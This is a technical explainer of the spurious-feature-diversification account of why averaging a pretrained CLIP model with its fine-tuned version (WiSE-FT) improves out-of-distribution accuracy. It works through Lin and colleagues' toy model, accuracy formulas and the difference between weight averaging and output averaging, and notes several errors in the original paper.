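# Spurious feature diversification as an explanation of why weight averaging is robust to distribution shift

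## Averaging a pretrained and a fine-tuned model, and the claim about spurious features

Weight averaging combines two neural networks into one by averaging their matching parameters. Researchers use it on image classifiers because the averaged network is often more accurate than either original on images unlike those in the training data. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation that differs from much of the earlier thinking about robustness. They argued that the averaged network uses a larger number of unreliable cues than either original, and that this helps because each cue then has less influence.

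### Fine-tuning and distribution shift

Developers usually train a large network on broad data first (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). Most of this work uses CLIP as the pretrained model. It was trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and training makes the vectors of each image and its caption more similar. CLIP can then classify images without fine-tuning. A user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. CLIP used this way is called a zero-shot model.

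Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, makes it much better at classifying new ImageNet photographs. Problems arise under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a training set in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

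The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because it predicts the label the same way before and after the shift. The landscape is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on shifted data.

### WiSE-FT and its results

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed to average the zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version, a method they named WiSE-FT. Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the zero-shot model, $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned model, and $f(x,\theta)$ for the scores, or logits, that the network gives the classes for an image $x$. The averaged model computes

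$$f\big(x,\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, so 0 gives the zero-shot model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the distribution shift. The two models' parameters can be matched one to one because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, with the caption vectors as the weights of its final layer. The averaged model is a single network that takes no more computation to run than either original. Output averaging, the more traditional method, takes twice as much because it runs both networks on each image and averages their logits.

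The main tests use five variants of ImageNet. Each has classes from the training data, but its images differ from the training photographs in some way.

- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original procedure for building ImageNet, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found a significant drop in accuracy even so.
- ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced, holds 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
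- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 real photographs that the makers kept because a common older network, ResNet-50, got them wrong, as *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of more than 50,000 hand-drawn sketches that cover all the ImageNet classes, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).
- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, in the description of *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

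For ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, Wortsman and colleagues report the following accuracies in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean of the five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 63.0 |

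Fine-tuning raises accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowers it by an average of 4.3 points across the variants. Accuracy rises by 9 points on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like ImageNet, and falls by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ImageNet-A. The averaged model scores higher than both original models on every dataset. Even choosing the better of the two original models for each variant would give a mean of only 59.9%. The averaged model does not need a precise choice of α, since its mean over the variants stays above the zero-shot figure at every tested value from 0.05 to 0.80. The mean peaks at 63.5% when α is 0.40.

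Other models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. For BASIC-L, a stronger image and text model, the zero-shot version scores 84.1% on the variants, the fine-tuned version 76.3% and the equal mix 83.4%. The average beats the zero-shot model only with a better choice of α, which raises its score to 85.0%.

It is surprising that averaging parameters works at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two networks trained from separate random starting points does no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues point to earlier findings that when networks share a starting point or part of their training, error often stays low along the straight line between them in parameter space. This would explain why the average still performs well, but not why it outperforms both networks.

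"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" examines a simpler case, in which fine-tuning changes only the final layer and averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. In this case, the two models tend to make mistakes on different images. The zero-shot model also has the larger gap between its top two scores under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned model has the larger gap on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow the model better suited to the data. This plausibly explains the average's performance on images that one of the two models gets right. It does not explain why the average also correctly classifies a fair number of images that both models get wrong, as Lin and colleagues found.

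### The older view: discard what is spurious

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses training data from several environments, such as different countries or cameras. In one environment, 80% of the cows might stand in green pasture, and in another, 90%. The link between cows and grass is unstable because its strength varies between environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a model should discard it.

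IRM therefore looks for a representation of the input, $\Phi$, on top of which one and the same classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. A representation that keeps the landscape breaks the constraint, because the best weight to put on "green" is different at 80% and at 90%. The constraint is hard to optimise directly, so in practice the method adds a penalty that grows as the classifier departs from the optimum in each environment.

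The goal behind IRM is to minimize a model's loss in the worst environment that could arise, $\max_e R^e(f)$. A small regression problem from the IRM paper shows how strict this is. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with random noise at each step. If $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1, the best linear prediction of $Y$ puts a weight of 10/11 on $X_2$ and 1/11 on $X_1$. At variance 20, the weight on $X_2$ is 20/21. Both predictors do very well in training. But if a new environment sets $X_2$ to one million regardless of $Y$, the first predictor is wrong by about 900,000. Since $X_2$ could take any value, only a predictor that gives it no weight has a finite worst-case loss, and halving the weight would not help.

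WiSE-FT is hard to reconcile with this view. Pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning and averaging are not designed to remove spurious features. If both original models rely on such features, their average presumably does too, and in the worst case it should fail as they do. Yet averaging gave large gains on real images, while methods designed to find invariance performed disappointingly.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites work suggesting that ordinary training, with no invariance constraint, was still state of the art on many problems with shifted data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor that is invariant over whole populations may not be invariant on a developer's finite samples. Lin and colleagues add that invariant learning needs many environments and strong regularisation, and is hard to optimise in large nonlinear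 networks. The older view is still in use, however. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification and deliberately varies the strength of the spurious correlations across its training sets, because IRM depends on that variation.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Lin and colleagues measure expected accuracy when spurious correlations break at random, rather than worst-case accuracy. A feature that misleads a model on some images lowers this expected accuracy by an amount that depends on which other features the model uses.

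### The dog, the cow and the camel

Lin and colleagues introduce their explanation by extending the cow and camel example. In the training photographs, dogs are black and appear on a floor, cows have dotted fur and appear on grass, and camels are brown and appear on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while another uses its shape and fur. Both classify all the training photographs correctly, because shape, fur and background indicate the same animal in each one.

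The test image shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass. The grass pulls one model towards "cow", and the brown fur pulls the other towards "camel".

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models give "dog" a score of 0.4 based on the shape, so its average score is also 0.4. Each model also gives a misleading 0.6 to a different wrong class, and averaging halves each of these scores to 0.3. The average therefore correctly predicts "dog", although each model alone is wrong.

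The mean corrects an image that both models get wrong only if the two spurious features point to different wrong classes and the shape counts for more than half as much as either of them. If the dog in the example had dotted fur, both models would score "cow" at 0.6, so the mean would too, and the prediction would still be wrong. If the dog stayed brown but the shape contributed only 0.3 and each model's spurious feature 0.7, the mean would be 0.3 for "dog" and 0.35 for each of the wrong classes, so the prediction would again be wrong.

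A third model that used only shape would classify all of these dogs correctly. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer spurious features to invariant ones, although the paper's title could leave that impression. It applies to the usual case, in which models have learned spurious features that nobody can reliably remove. Using a mixture of many such features is then safer, on average, than relying heavily on a few.

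The example also averages two models' outputs, whereas WiSE-FT averages their parameters. Lin and colleagues treat the two operations as similar at this stage of the argument.

### Three claims in one

Applied to CLIP, the explanation combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the ones before it held.

- The zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model rely on different spurious features.
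- Their weight average uses the spurious features of both.
- This wider use of spurious features is what raises accuracy under shift.

Lin and colleagues claim that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use different features. Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, so the two might not differ much. If fine-tuning only strengthened spurious features that CLIP already relied on, averaging would have little to diversify. Lin and colleagues support their claim with GradCAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a prediction. The maps for the two models highlight different regions, which is evidence that the models use different features. But a heat map shows only location, and a highlighted region may contain an invariant feature rather than a spurious one.

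Even if the original models differ, averaging their parameters might blur the features of both, or one model's features might dominate the other's. The second risk led Lin and colleagues to propose a modified method, balanced averaging (BANG). They interpret the averaged model's heat maps as showing that it uses a more diverse set of features than either original.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because averaging changes several things at once. Suppose one model recognises dogs by their ears and the other by their legs. The average would then have more invariant features, and its accuracy could rise even if spurious features contributed nothing. Lin and colleagues also discuss rival explanations for the success of averaging in general, and find them insufficient. One is that averaging leads to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes in the parameters do little harm,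 and another is that it reduces the variance of predictions. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to know which features are spurious and how much each model relies on them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to find out for real photographs.

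## The general formula and the assumptions that carry it

Lin and colleagues used a toy model to derive a formula for accuracy under distribution shift. In the model, unlike in real photographs, the designer chooses which features are spurious and how strongly a classifier relies on each. The formula supports their view that averaging helps by spreading a classifier's reliance across more spurious features, so that each has less influence. It also shows that adding spurious features often lowers accuracy unless the invariant signal grows too.

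### From features to predictions

The toy model has three equally common classes, say dog, cow and camel. A classifier uses $n_v$ invariant features and $n_s$ spurious ones. Every feature indicates the true class in training, so the fitted classifier weights them all equally. It scores each class by counting the features that indicate it, and predicts the class with the highest score. The features also contain random noise, but Lin and colleagues assume so little of it that it only decides ties.

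Under shift, the invariant features still indicate the true class. Each spurious feature keeps its link to the label with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, the shift probability, it instead indicates a class drawn at random from the three. The draw can land on the true class, so a spurious feature indicates the true class with probability $1-2p/3$ and each wrong class with probability $p/3$. At $p=0.9$, a severe shift, these probabilities are 40% for the true class and 30% for each wrong class, so spurious features in this model are still slightly better than chance on average.

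### Deriving the formula

Take a picture of a dog, and consider the lead of "dog" over "cow", meaning the difference between their scores. Each invariant feature adds 1 to the lead. A spurious feature adds 1 if it indicates "dog", subtracts 1 if it indicates "cow" and leaves the lead unchanged if it indicates "camel". On average it adds

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2p}{3}\right)-\tfrac{p}{3}=1-p,$$

with a variance of $p(5-3p)/3$. The features shift independently, so their means and variances add up. The lead has mean $n_v+(1-p)n_s$ and variance $n_s\,p(5-3p)/3$.

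The same holds for the lead of "dog" over "camel", and the classifier is right when both leads are positive. The two leads tend to rise and fall together, because a spurious feature that indicates "dog" raises both. Each spurious feature contributes $p(4-3p)/3$ to their covariance. When there are many spurious features, the two leads approximately follow a joint normal distribution. Dividing both by $\sqrt{n_s}$ gives the result for a single model in what Lin and colleagues call Proposition 2:

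$$\text{OOD accuracy}\approx F_p(t),\qquad t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

Here $F_p(t)$ is the probability that two normal variables are both positive, when each has mean $t$ and variance $p(5-3p)/3$ and their covariance is $p(4-3p)/3$. Because $F_p(t)$ rises with $t$, the model with the higher $t$ is more accurate for a given shift probability under this approximation.

Proposition 2 also covers output averaging. Let the second model use $n_v'$ invariant and $n_s'$ spurious features, and let $n_{so}$ be the number of spurious features that both models use. Then

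$$t_{\text{average}}=\frac{(1-p)(n_s+n_s')+n_v+n_v'}{\sqrt{n_s+n_s'+2n_{so}}}.$$

The term $2n_{so}$ arises because a shared feature counts twice in the sum of the two scores. Doubling a random quantity multiplies its variance by four, while adding two independent quantities with the same variance only doubles the variance.

If the two models use equal numbers of features and have no spurious features in common, $t$ becomes $\sqrt2\,t$. The numerator doubles because the invariant features all shift the score in the same direction, while the denominator grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because the errors of the spurious features partly cancel. If the models instead share all their spurious features, the denominator also doubles and $t$ does not change. In this setting, weight averaging gives the same predictions as output averaging as long as the two models have no features in common.

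### How accurate the approximation is

The normal approximation assumes many features, but some of the models that Lin and colleagues analyse have only a few. For small models, we can calculate the classifier's exact accuracy by going through every combination of shifted features. The table compares the exact and approximate accuracies at $p=0.9$.

| Features used | $t$ | Accuracy from the formula | Exact accuracy |
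|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invariant, 3 spurious | 1.33 | 90.6% | 86.5% |
| 4 invariant, 6 spurious | 1.88 | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 invariant, 6 spurious | 1.06 | 83.6% | 80.6% |

The second row is the average of two models that are like the one in the first row but share no features with each other. The formula's figures are up to four percentage points too high, but they rank the three models correctly. The exact figure in the first row matches the $1-5p^3/27$ that Lin and colleagues derive in their appendix. Their main text prints $1-p^3/9$, which would give 91.9%.

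Lin and colleagues also checked their theory by simulating data from the toy model 1,000 times, each time with 20,000 training and 10,000 test examples. The simulated accuracies for the first two rows were 86.6% and 97.4%. They also simulated two larger models, one with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features and the other with 4 and 20. The simulation gave 94.0% and 89.4% for these models and 97.8% for their average, while the theory predicted 94.1%, 91.0% and 98.0%. This agreement shows that the algebra is sound, but not that real images behave like the toy data, because the simulation follows the same assumptions as the theory.

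### When more spurious features help

The third row of the table conflicts with a simple reading of the paper's title. The model in that row keeps its 2 invariant features but uses 6 spurious features instead of 3. Each spurious feature has a smaller share of the total influence, yet accuracy falls from 86.5% to 80.6%.

To see why, write the formula as

$$t=(1-p)\sqrt{n_s}+\frac{n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}.$$

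The first term grows with the number of spurious features, because each is slightly informative on average. The second term shrinks, because the added randomness drowns out the invariant features. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $t$ falls until

$$n_s=\frac{n_v}{1-p}$$

and rises only after that. With 2 invariant features and $p=0.9$, the turning point is at 20 spurious features. The recovery is also slow. A model would need about 133 spurious features to get back to the $t$ that it had with 3. For a milder shift, with $p=0.5$, the turning point is at only 4. At $p=1$, a spurious feature carries no information at all after the shift, so adding more never helps.

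Averaging two similar models avoids this problem because it doubles the invariant signal along with the number of spurious features. The second model does not need to supply new invariant features for this. Suppose two models each use 2 invariant and 3 spurious features, and consider what happens to their output average when they share some of them:

- If they share both invariant features but have different spurious features, accuracy still rises from 86.5% to 97.3%. An invariant feature always indicates the true class, so counting it twice is as good as finding another.
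- If they share all three spurious features but have different invariant features, accuracy stays at 86.5%. The average doubles the invariant signal, but it also doubles the influence of each spurious feature.

This comparison is the best support for Lin and colleagues' explanation within their own model. When the balance between invariant and spurious influence stays fixed, spreading the spurious influence over more features raises accuracy, but it does not make up for a worse balance.

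Lin and colleagues illustrate this limit by fixing one model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features at $p=0.9$, and varying its partner from 0 to 5 invariant and from 0 to 20 spurious features. Averaging helps in most cases but hurts when the partner has no invariant features. The formula gives $t=1.57$ for the first model alone. Averaging it with a partner that has 20 new spurious features and no invariant ones lowers $t$ to 1.42. If that partner also has one invariant feature, $t$ is 1.58, about the same as for the first model alone. With five invariant features, $t$ is 2.21.

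The partner can therefore be much weaker than the first model and still be useful, as long as it has some invariant signal. Later work on training methods for learning more of the useful features also treats diversity as only part of what matters. *Rich feature learning via diversification* (2026) defines rich features as both highly informative and diverse.

### A toy version of WiSE-FT

Lin and colleagues use the formula to reproduce the pattern seen with WiSE-FT, in which fine-tuning lowers accuracy under shift but averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models raises it above that of either one. In their example, the pretrained model has 2 invariant and 4 spurious features, the fine-tuned model has 1 and 6, the two models share no features, and $p$ is again 0.9. The paper mistakenly gives $t=0.97$ for the fine-tuned model, but the formula gives $1.6/\sqrt6=0.65$. The table uses the corrected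 value and adds exact accuracies.

| Model | Invariant | Spurious | $t$ | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 6 | 0.65 | 65.0% |
| Average | 3 | 10 | 1.26 | 87.7% |

The average still beats both models after the correction, even though one is almost 20 points worse than the other.

The same method shows which of the fine-tuned model's features produce the gain. If it contributed only its 6 spurious features, the average would have 2 invariant and 10 spurious features and an accuracy of 77.8%, which is worse than the pretrained model alone. If it contributed only its invariant feature, accuracy would be 95.1%. In this illustration, the gain comes from the extra invariant feature, and the fine-tuned model's spurious features reduce that gain. Their diversity helps in the sense that they would do more damage if the same total influence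 were concentrated in fewer features.

The illustration should also explain the large gain in ImageNet accuracy that is the reason to fine-tune CLIP. Lin and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's higher in-distribution accuracy in their illustration to its using 7 features rather than 6, but their own proof shows that in-distribution accuracy does not depend on the number of features. Using more features raises the true class's score but also adds noise. With $n$ features, the true class's score exceeds each wrong class's by $n$ in training, and the noise in that margin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma n$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level of one feature, so the ratio of margin to noise is the same for every $n$.

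Every model in the theory therefore has an in-distribution accuracy close to 100%. The toy model can show how averaging might help after a shift, but it cannot show an in-distribution gain from fine-tuning. To reproduce both parts of the WiSE-FT result, a theory would need features that are imperfect in training, or classes that some features do not distinguish.

### If spurious features fail together

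The $\sqrt2$ gain depends on spurious features shifting independently. In the opposite extreme case, one random draw decides what all of them indicate. At $p=0.9$, they all indicate the true class with probability 0.4, and otherwise they all indicate the same wrong class. The model with 2 invariant and 3 spurious features is then right 40% of the time, because the 3 spurious features outweigh the 2 invariant ones whenever they mislead. Averaging two such models adds spurious features but leaves accuracy at 40%, because 6 misleading features still outweigh 4 invariant ones.

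An experiment by Lin and colleagues confirms this for trained networks. They made images of digits with coloured patches that all carried the same spurious cue. With ten classes, a network that predicts only from this cue should have an accuracy of $1-0.9\times0.9=19\%$ at $p=0.9$. Two networks scored 19.3% and 19.5%, and averaging their outputs gave 19.3%.

Real shifts probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose that the contributions of any two spurious features to the lead have correlation $c$, whether the features belong to the same model or to different ones. Averaging two equal models without overlap then multiplies $t$ by

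$$\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n_s-1)c}{1+(2n_s-1)c}}$$

instead of $\sqrt2$. With 3 spurious features per model and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.26 rather than 1.41. With 20 spurious features per model, the same correlation reduces it to 1.09. A weak tendency to fail together can thus remove most of the benefit when models already use many features.

Some correlation is likely because one shift can affect several features at once. A hand-drawn sketch lacks a photograph's colour, texture and background, and an animal photographed indoors loses both its usual scenery and its usual lighting. In cases like these, a feature may also be missing rather than misleading, which the toy model does not allow for. The independence assumption is most plausible for features with unrelated causes, such as an animal's fur and the location of the photograph.

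### The number of classes

Lin and colleagues state the main results for three classes and extend them to more in the appendix. With two classes, the argument for the $\sqrt2$ gain still holds, because each spurious feature adds $1-p$ to the lead on average and the errors still partly cancel. But output averaging can then never correct an image that both models get wrong, because adding two negative leads gives a negative lead. The formula's gain would come entirely from images that one of the two models gets right. Higher accuracy after averaging is therefore not by itself evidence that the two models were misled towards different wrong classes, as in the example of the brown dog on grass.

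With many classes, the toy model's task becomes too easy. If a shifted feature could indicate any of 1,000 classes with equal probability, three spurious features would rarely agree on the same wrong one. The model with 2 invariant and 3 spurious features would be about 99.9% accurate at $p=0.9$, leaving averaging almost nothing to improve. The fine-tuned CLIP model was far less accurate than that on the ImageNet variants. Real misleading cues presumably point to a few related classes, such as another breed of dog when the image shows a dog. Such errors coincide more often, so averaging cancels fewer of them.

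### Average and worst-case accuracy

Lin and colleagues based their data model on those of Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) and Wald and colleagues (2022). They describe that earlier theory, like invariant risk minimization, as concerned with worst-case accuracy. Averaging looks good in their own analysis because they switched to expected accuracy.

The difference is large in the toy model because each random draw applies to a whole environment, so if one dog in an environment appears on grass, all the dogs there do. Apart from ties, a model's accuracy on dogs in any one environment is therefore close to either 100% or 0%. The 86.5% in the first table is an average over many environments, so a developer who uses the model in only one of them will not usually see that accuracy.

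Averaging makes severe failure on a class less likely, but no less severe when it happens. At $p=0.9$, the model with 2 invariant and 3 spurious features gets nearly all the images of a given class wrong in 5.4% of environments, compared with 1.0% for the average of two such models. Both can still fail completely, so both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

In the toy model, a classifier withstands every possible shift only if it has more invariant than spurious features. If neither of two models meets this condition, their average cannot either. Averaging them therefore cannot guarantee robustness in every environment, however different their spurious features are.

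Lin and colleagues object that worst-case theory cannot explain why averaging works so well in practice. The criticism is fair if the aim is to explain benchmark results, since benchmarks measure accuracy over many images, not a guarantee against every possible shift. But expected accuracy depends on which shifts one expects. The formula assumes that shifts are drawn at random and leave spurious features slightly informative, while the worst-case measure needs no assumption about which shifts to expect.

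A shift that reverses the correlations would break this assumption. Suppose each spurious feature now indicates the true class with probability 0.2 and each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.4. It then lowers the true class's lead by 0.2 on average. A model with 2 invariant and 20 spurious features has an expected lead of $2-4=-2$, so $t$ is negative. Averaging it with an equal model that has different spurious features still multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt2$, which now moves it further below zero. The errors cancel as before, but this leaves a more consistent preference for the wrong classes, so the average is less accurate than either model alone.

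## Why averaging weights can differ from averaging outputs

The formula for accuracy under shift describes output averaging, whereas WiSE-FT averages parameters. In the toy model, the methods differ only when the two models being averaged share features, because weight averaging then gives the shared features more influence than output averaging does. Lin and colleagues use this difference to explain results in several earlier papers, where weight averaging was more accurate than output averaging under distribution shift. They describe their explanation as the first.

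The extra influence of shared features helps if they are invariant and hurts if they are spurious. The explanation therefore depends on which features a pretrained and a fine-tuned model share, which nobody has measured directly.

### Two layers, two averages

A classifier in the toy model has two parts. The first is a feature mask, which has a 1 for each feature the classifier uses and a 0 for each feature it ignores. The second is a layer of class weights, which turns the selected features into a score for each class. A feature affects the scores only if it passes through both parts.

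Suppose one model uses the background of a picture and the other does not. Averaging their outputs halves the background's influence, because the second model adds nothing. Averaging their weights halves both the mask's entry for the background and the class weights attached to it, so the background keeps a quarter of its influence. A feature that both models use keeps its full influence either way.

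| | Influence in a model that uses it | After output averaging | After weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that one model uses | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Feature that both models use | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratios matter for the prediction, so Lin and colleagues give an unshared feature a weight of 1 under both methods. A shared feature gets a weight of 2 under output averaging and 4 under weight averaging. We can think of a feature's weight as its number of votes for the class it indicates. If the models share no features, every feature has one vote under both methods, so the methods agree.

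Weight averaging also combines each model's mask with the other model's class weights. For unshared features, these combinations contribute nothing because the toy model represents different features by perpendicular vectors. The background, for example, has no effect on the score from the class weights for fur. Features in a real network may not be perpendicular.

### The link to real networks

Lin and colleagues justify this two-part classifier by comparing it with a small neural network. Let the first layer have weights $A$ and the second layer weights $B$. Between them sits a ReLU, a function that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights $A_0$ and $B_0$ by small amounts $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. If these changes do not switch any hidden unit on or off, the network's output for an input $X$ is

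$$f(X)=\underbrace{B_0DA_0X}_{\text{fixed}}+\underbrace{(\Delta B\,DA_0+B_0D\,\Delta A)X}_{\text{linear}}+\underbrace{\Delta B\,D\,\Delta A\,X}_{\text{product}},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

Now take two fine-tuned models with changes $(\Delta A_1,\Delta B_1)$ and $(\Delta A_2,\Delta B_2)$. Both kinds of averaging leave the fixed term as it is and average the linear terms in the same way. They differ only in the product term. Output averaging takes the mean of two products, while weight averaging takes the product of two means. Subtracting one from the other gives

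$$f_{\text{weight}}-f_{\text{output}}=-\tfrac14\,(\Delta B_1-\Delta B_2)\,D\,(\Delta A_1-\Delta A_2)\,X.$$

The methods can therefore differ only if the two models differ in both layers. This agrees with Wortsman and colleagues' observation that the methods coincide when fine-tuning changes only the final layer. It also matches the toy model, where the mask corresponds to $\Delta A$ and the class weights to $\Delta B$. Features that both models use cancel in the differences, and each remaining feature loses a further quarter of its original influence.

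The comparison suits two fine-tuned models better than it suits WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. The pretrained model's changes are zero by definition, so in the toy model's terms it would have no features to share with the fine-tuned model. The difference between the methods then reduces to $-\tfrac14\,\Delta B\,D\,\Delta A\,X$, because weight averaging keeps a quarter of the effect of changing both layers together and output averaging keeps half. That effect may be harmful under shift, but the expansion doesn't imply this.

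One could instead measure both models' changes from an earlier point, such as the random weights from which pretraining began. The pretrained model's change would then include features that the other model could share, but the changes would no longer be small, and many hidden units would switch on or off. The expansion shows that averaging weights and averaging outputs can differ because layers are multiplied together, but not that shared features account for the difference in CLIP, which also has many more than two layers.

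### One shared feature of each kind

Lin and colleagues work through a case, their Example 3, in which two models each use 2 invariant and 3 spurious features and have one of each kind in common. Under weight averaging, the invariant features have $1+4+1=6$ votes, the shared spurious feature has 4, and the four unshared spurious features have one each. Under output averaging, the invariant features have 4 votes and the shared spurious feature has 2. With shift probability $p$, the accuracies are

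$$\text{weight: } 1-\frac{4p^4}{81}-\frac{8p^5}{243},\qquad \text{output: } 1-\frac{4p^4}{81}-\frac{9p^5}{243}.$$

At $p=0.9$, weight averaging scores 94.8% and output averaging 94.6%. Lin and colleagues swap the two methods' formulas in the statement of their Proposition 5, which would make output averaging the better one. The formulas are correctly assigned in their proof, and a direct count of the votes confirms this. Weight averaging also does better in their simulation, by 94.3% to 94.0%.

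The whole difference comes from one kind of picture, such as a picture of a dog in which all four unshared spurious features indicate "cow" and the shared one indicates "camel". Output averaging gives "dog" and "cow" 4 votes each, so random noise breaks the tie and half of these pictures are misclassified. Weight averaging gives "dog" 6 votes and the other two classes 4 each. The same happens with "cow" and "camel" exchanged.

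Both methods do better here than either model alone (86.5%), but worse than the 97.3% they reach when the models share no features. In this example, sharing a spurious feature lowers accuracy by about ten times the difference between the two ways of averaging.

The difference is small because two large effects nearly cancel. We can separate them by counting votes for other patterns of feature sharing. Each model again uses 2 invariant and 3 spurious features, with $p=0.9$.

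| Features that the models share | Weight averaging | Output averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| One invariant | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Both invariant | 100% | 97.3% |
| One spurious | 75.5% | 94.6% |
| All three spurious | 67.6% | 86.5% |
| One invariant and one spurious | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Sharing invariant features does not affect output averaging, but it improves weight averaging because the shared features keep their full influence while the unshared spurious features fall to a quarter of theirs. If the models share only a spurious feature, weight averaging is much less accurate than either original model, because that feature then has 4 votes, as many as all the invariant features together.

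Weight averaging in the toy model therefore favours the features that both models use. If these are mainly invariant features, averaging shifts influence from spurious features to invariant ones. This is closer to the older aim of relying on stable features than to the idea that having many spurious features helps. Diversity still matters, because the spurious features lose influence only if the models use different ones.

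In a simulation by Lin and colleagues with larger models, averaging weights also did better than averaging outputs. The two models each used 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the invariant features but only 1 of the spurious ones. Individually, the models scored 94.3% and 93.9%, while their output average scored 98.9% and their weight average scored 99.9%.

### Errors that only weight averaging corrects

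When there are only two classes and both models misclassify a picture, averaging their outputs can never correct the error, but averaging their weights can. Suppose two models use the same two invariant features, and each also uses three spurious features that the other lacks. In some picture, all six spurious features indicate the wrong class.

| | Votes for the true class | Votes for the wrong class |
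|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 2 | 3 |
| Output average | 4 | 6 |
| Weight average | 8 | 6 |

The same can happen in the example of the dog, the cow and the camel. If the dog on the grass has dotted fur, the average of the outputs favours "cow" by 0.6 to 0.4. Weight averaging would leave the score from the shared shape at 0.4. If it cut the influence of grass and fur to a quarter, as in the toy model, each would add only 0.15 to "cow", and "dog" would win by 0.4 to 0.3.

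When WiSE-FT's weight average correctly classifies an image that both original models get wrong, the two models may have been misled towards different classes, as in the original example, or they may have made the same mistake for different reasons. Counting such images can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the two models' wrong answers could.

The two-class case also qualifies what the toy model implies about worst-case accuracy. If neither model has more invariant than spurious features, averaging their outputs cannot make them withstand every possible shift. Averaging their weights sometimes can. Here the invariant features have 8 votes and all the spurious features together have only 6, so no shift can mislead the weight average. In general, this protection requires

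$$n_v+n_v'+2n_{vo}>n_s+n_s'+2n_{so},$$

where $n_{vo}$ is the number of invariant features that both models use, and the other symbols are as before. Two models of the same size that share all their invariant features and none of their spurious ones meet this condition if each has fewer than twice as many spurious features as invariant ones.

Weight averaging can also remove such protection. Suppose two models each have three invariant features that the other lacks, and both use the same two spurious features. When both spurious features indicate the same wrong class, the invariant features still outvote them by 3 to 2 in each model and by 6 to 4 in the output average, so all three predictors withstand every shift. The weight average has 6 invariant votes against 8 spurious ones, so it fails in this case.

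### How much the models must share

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues extend their approximate formula to weight averaging. As before, accuracy rises with $t$. Their Proposition 3 gives

$$t_{\text{weight}}=\frac{(1-p)(n_s+n_s'+2n_{so})+n_v+n_v'+2n_{vo}}{\sqrt{n_s+n_s'+14n_{so}}}.$$

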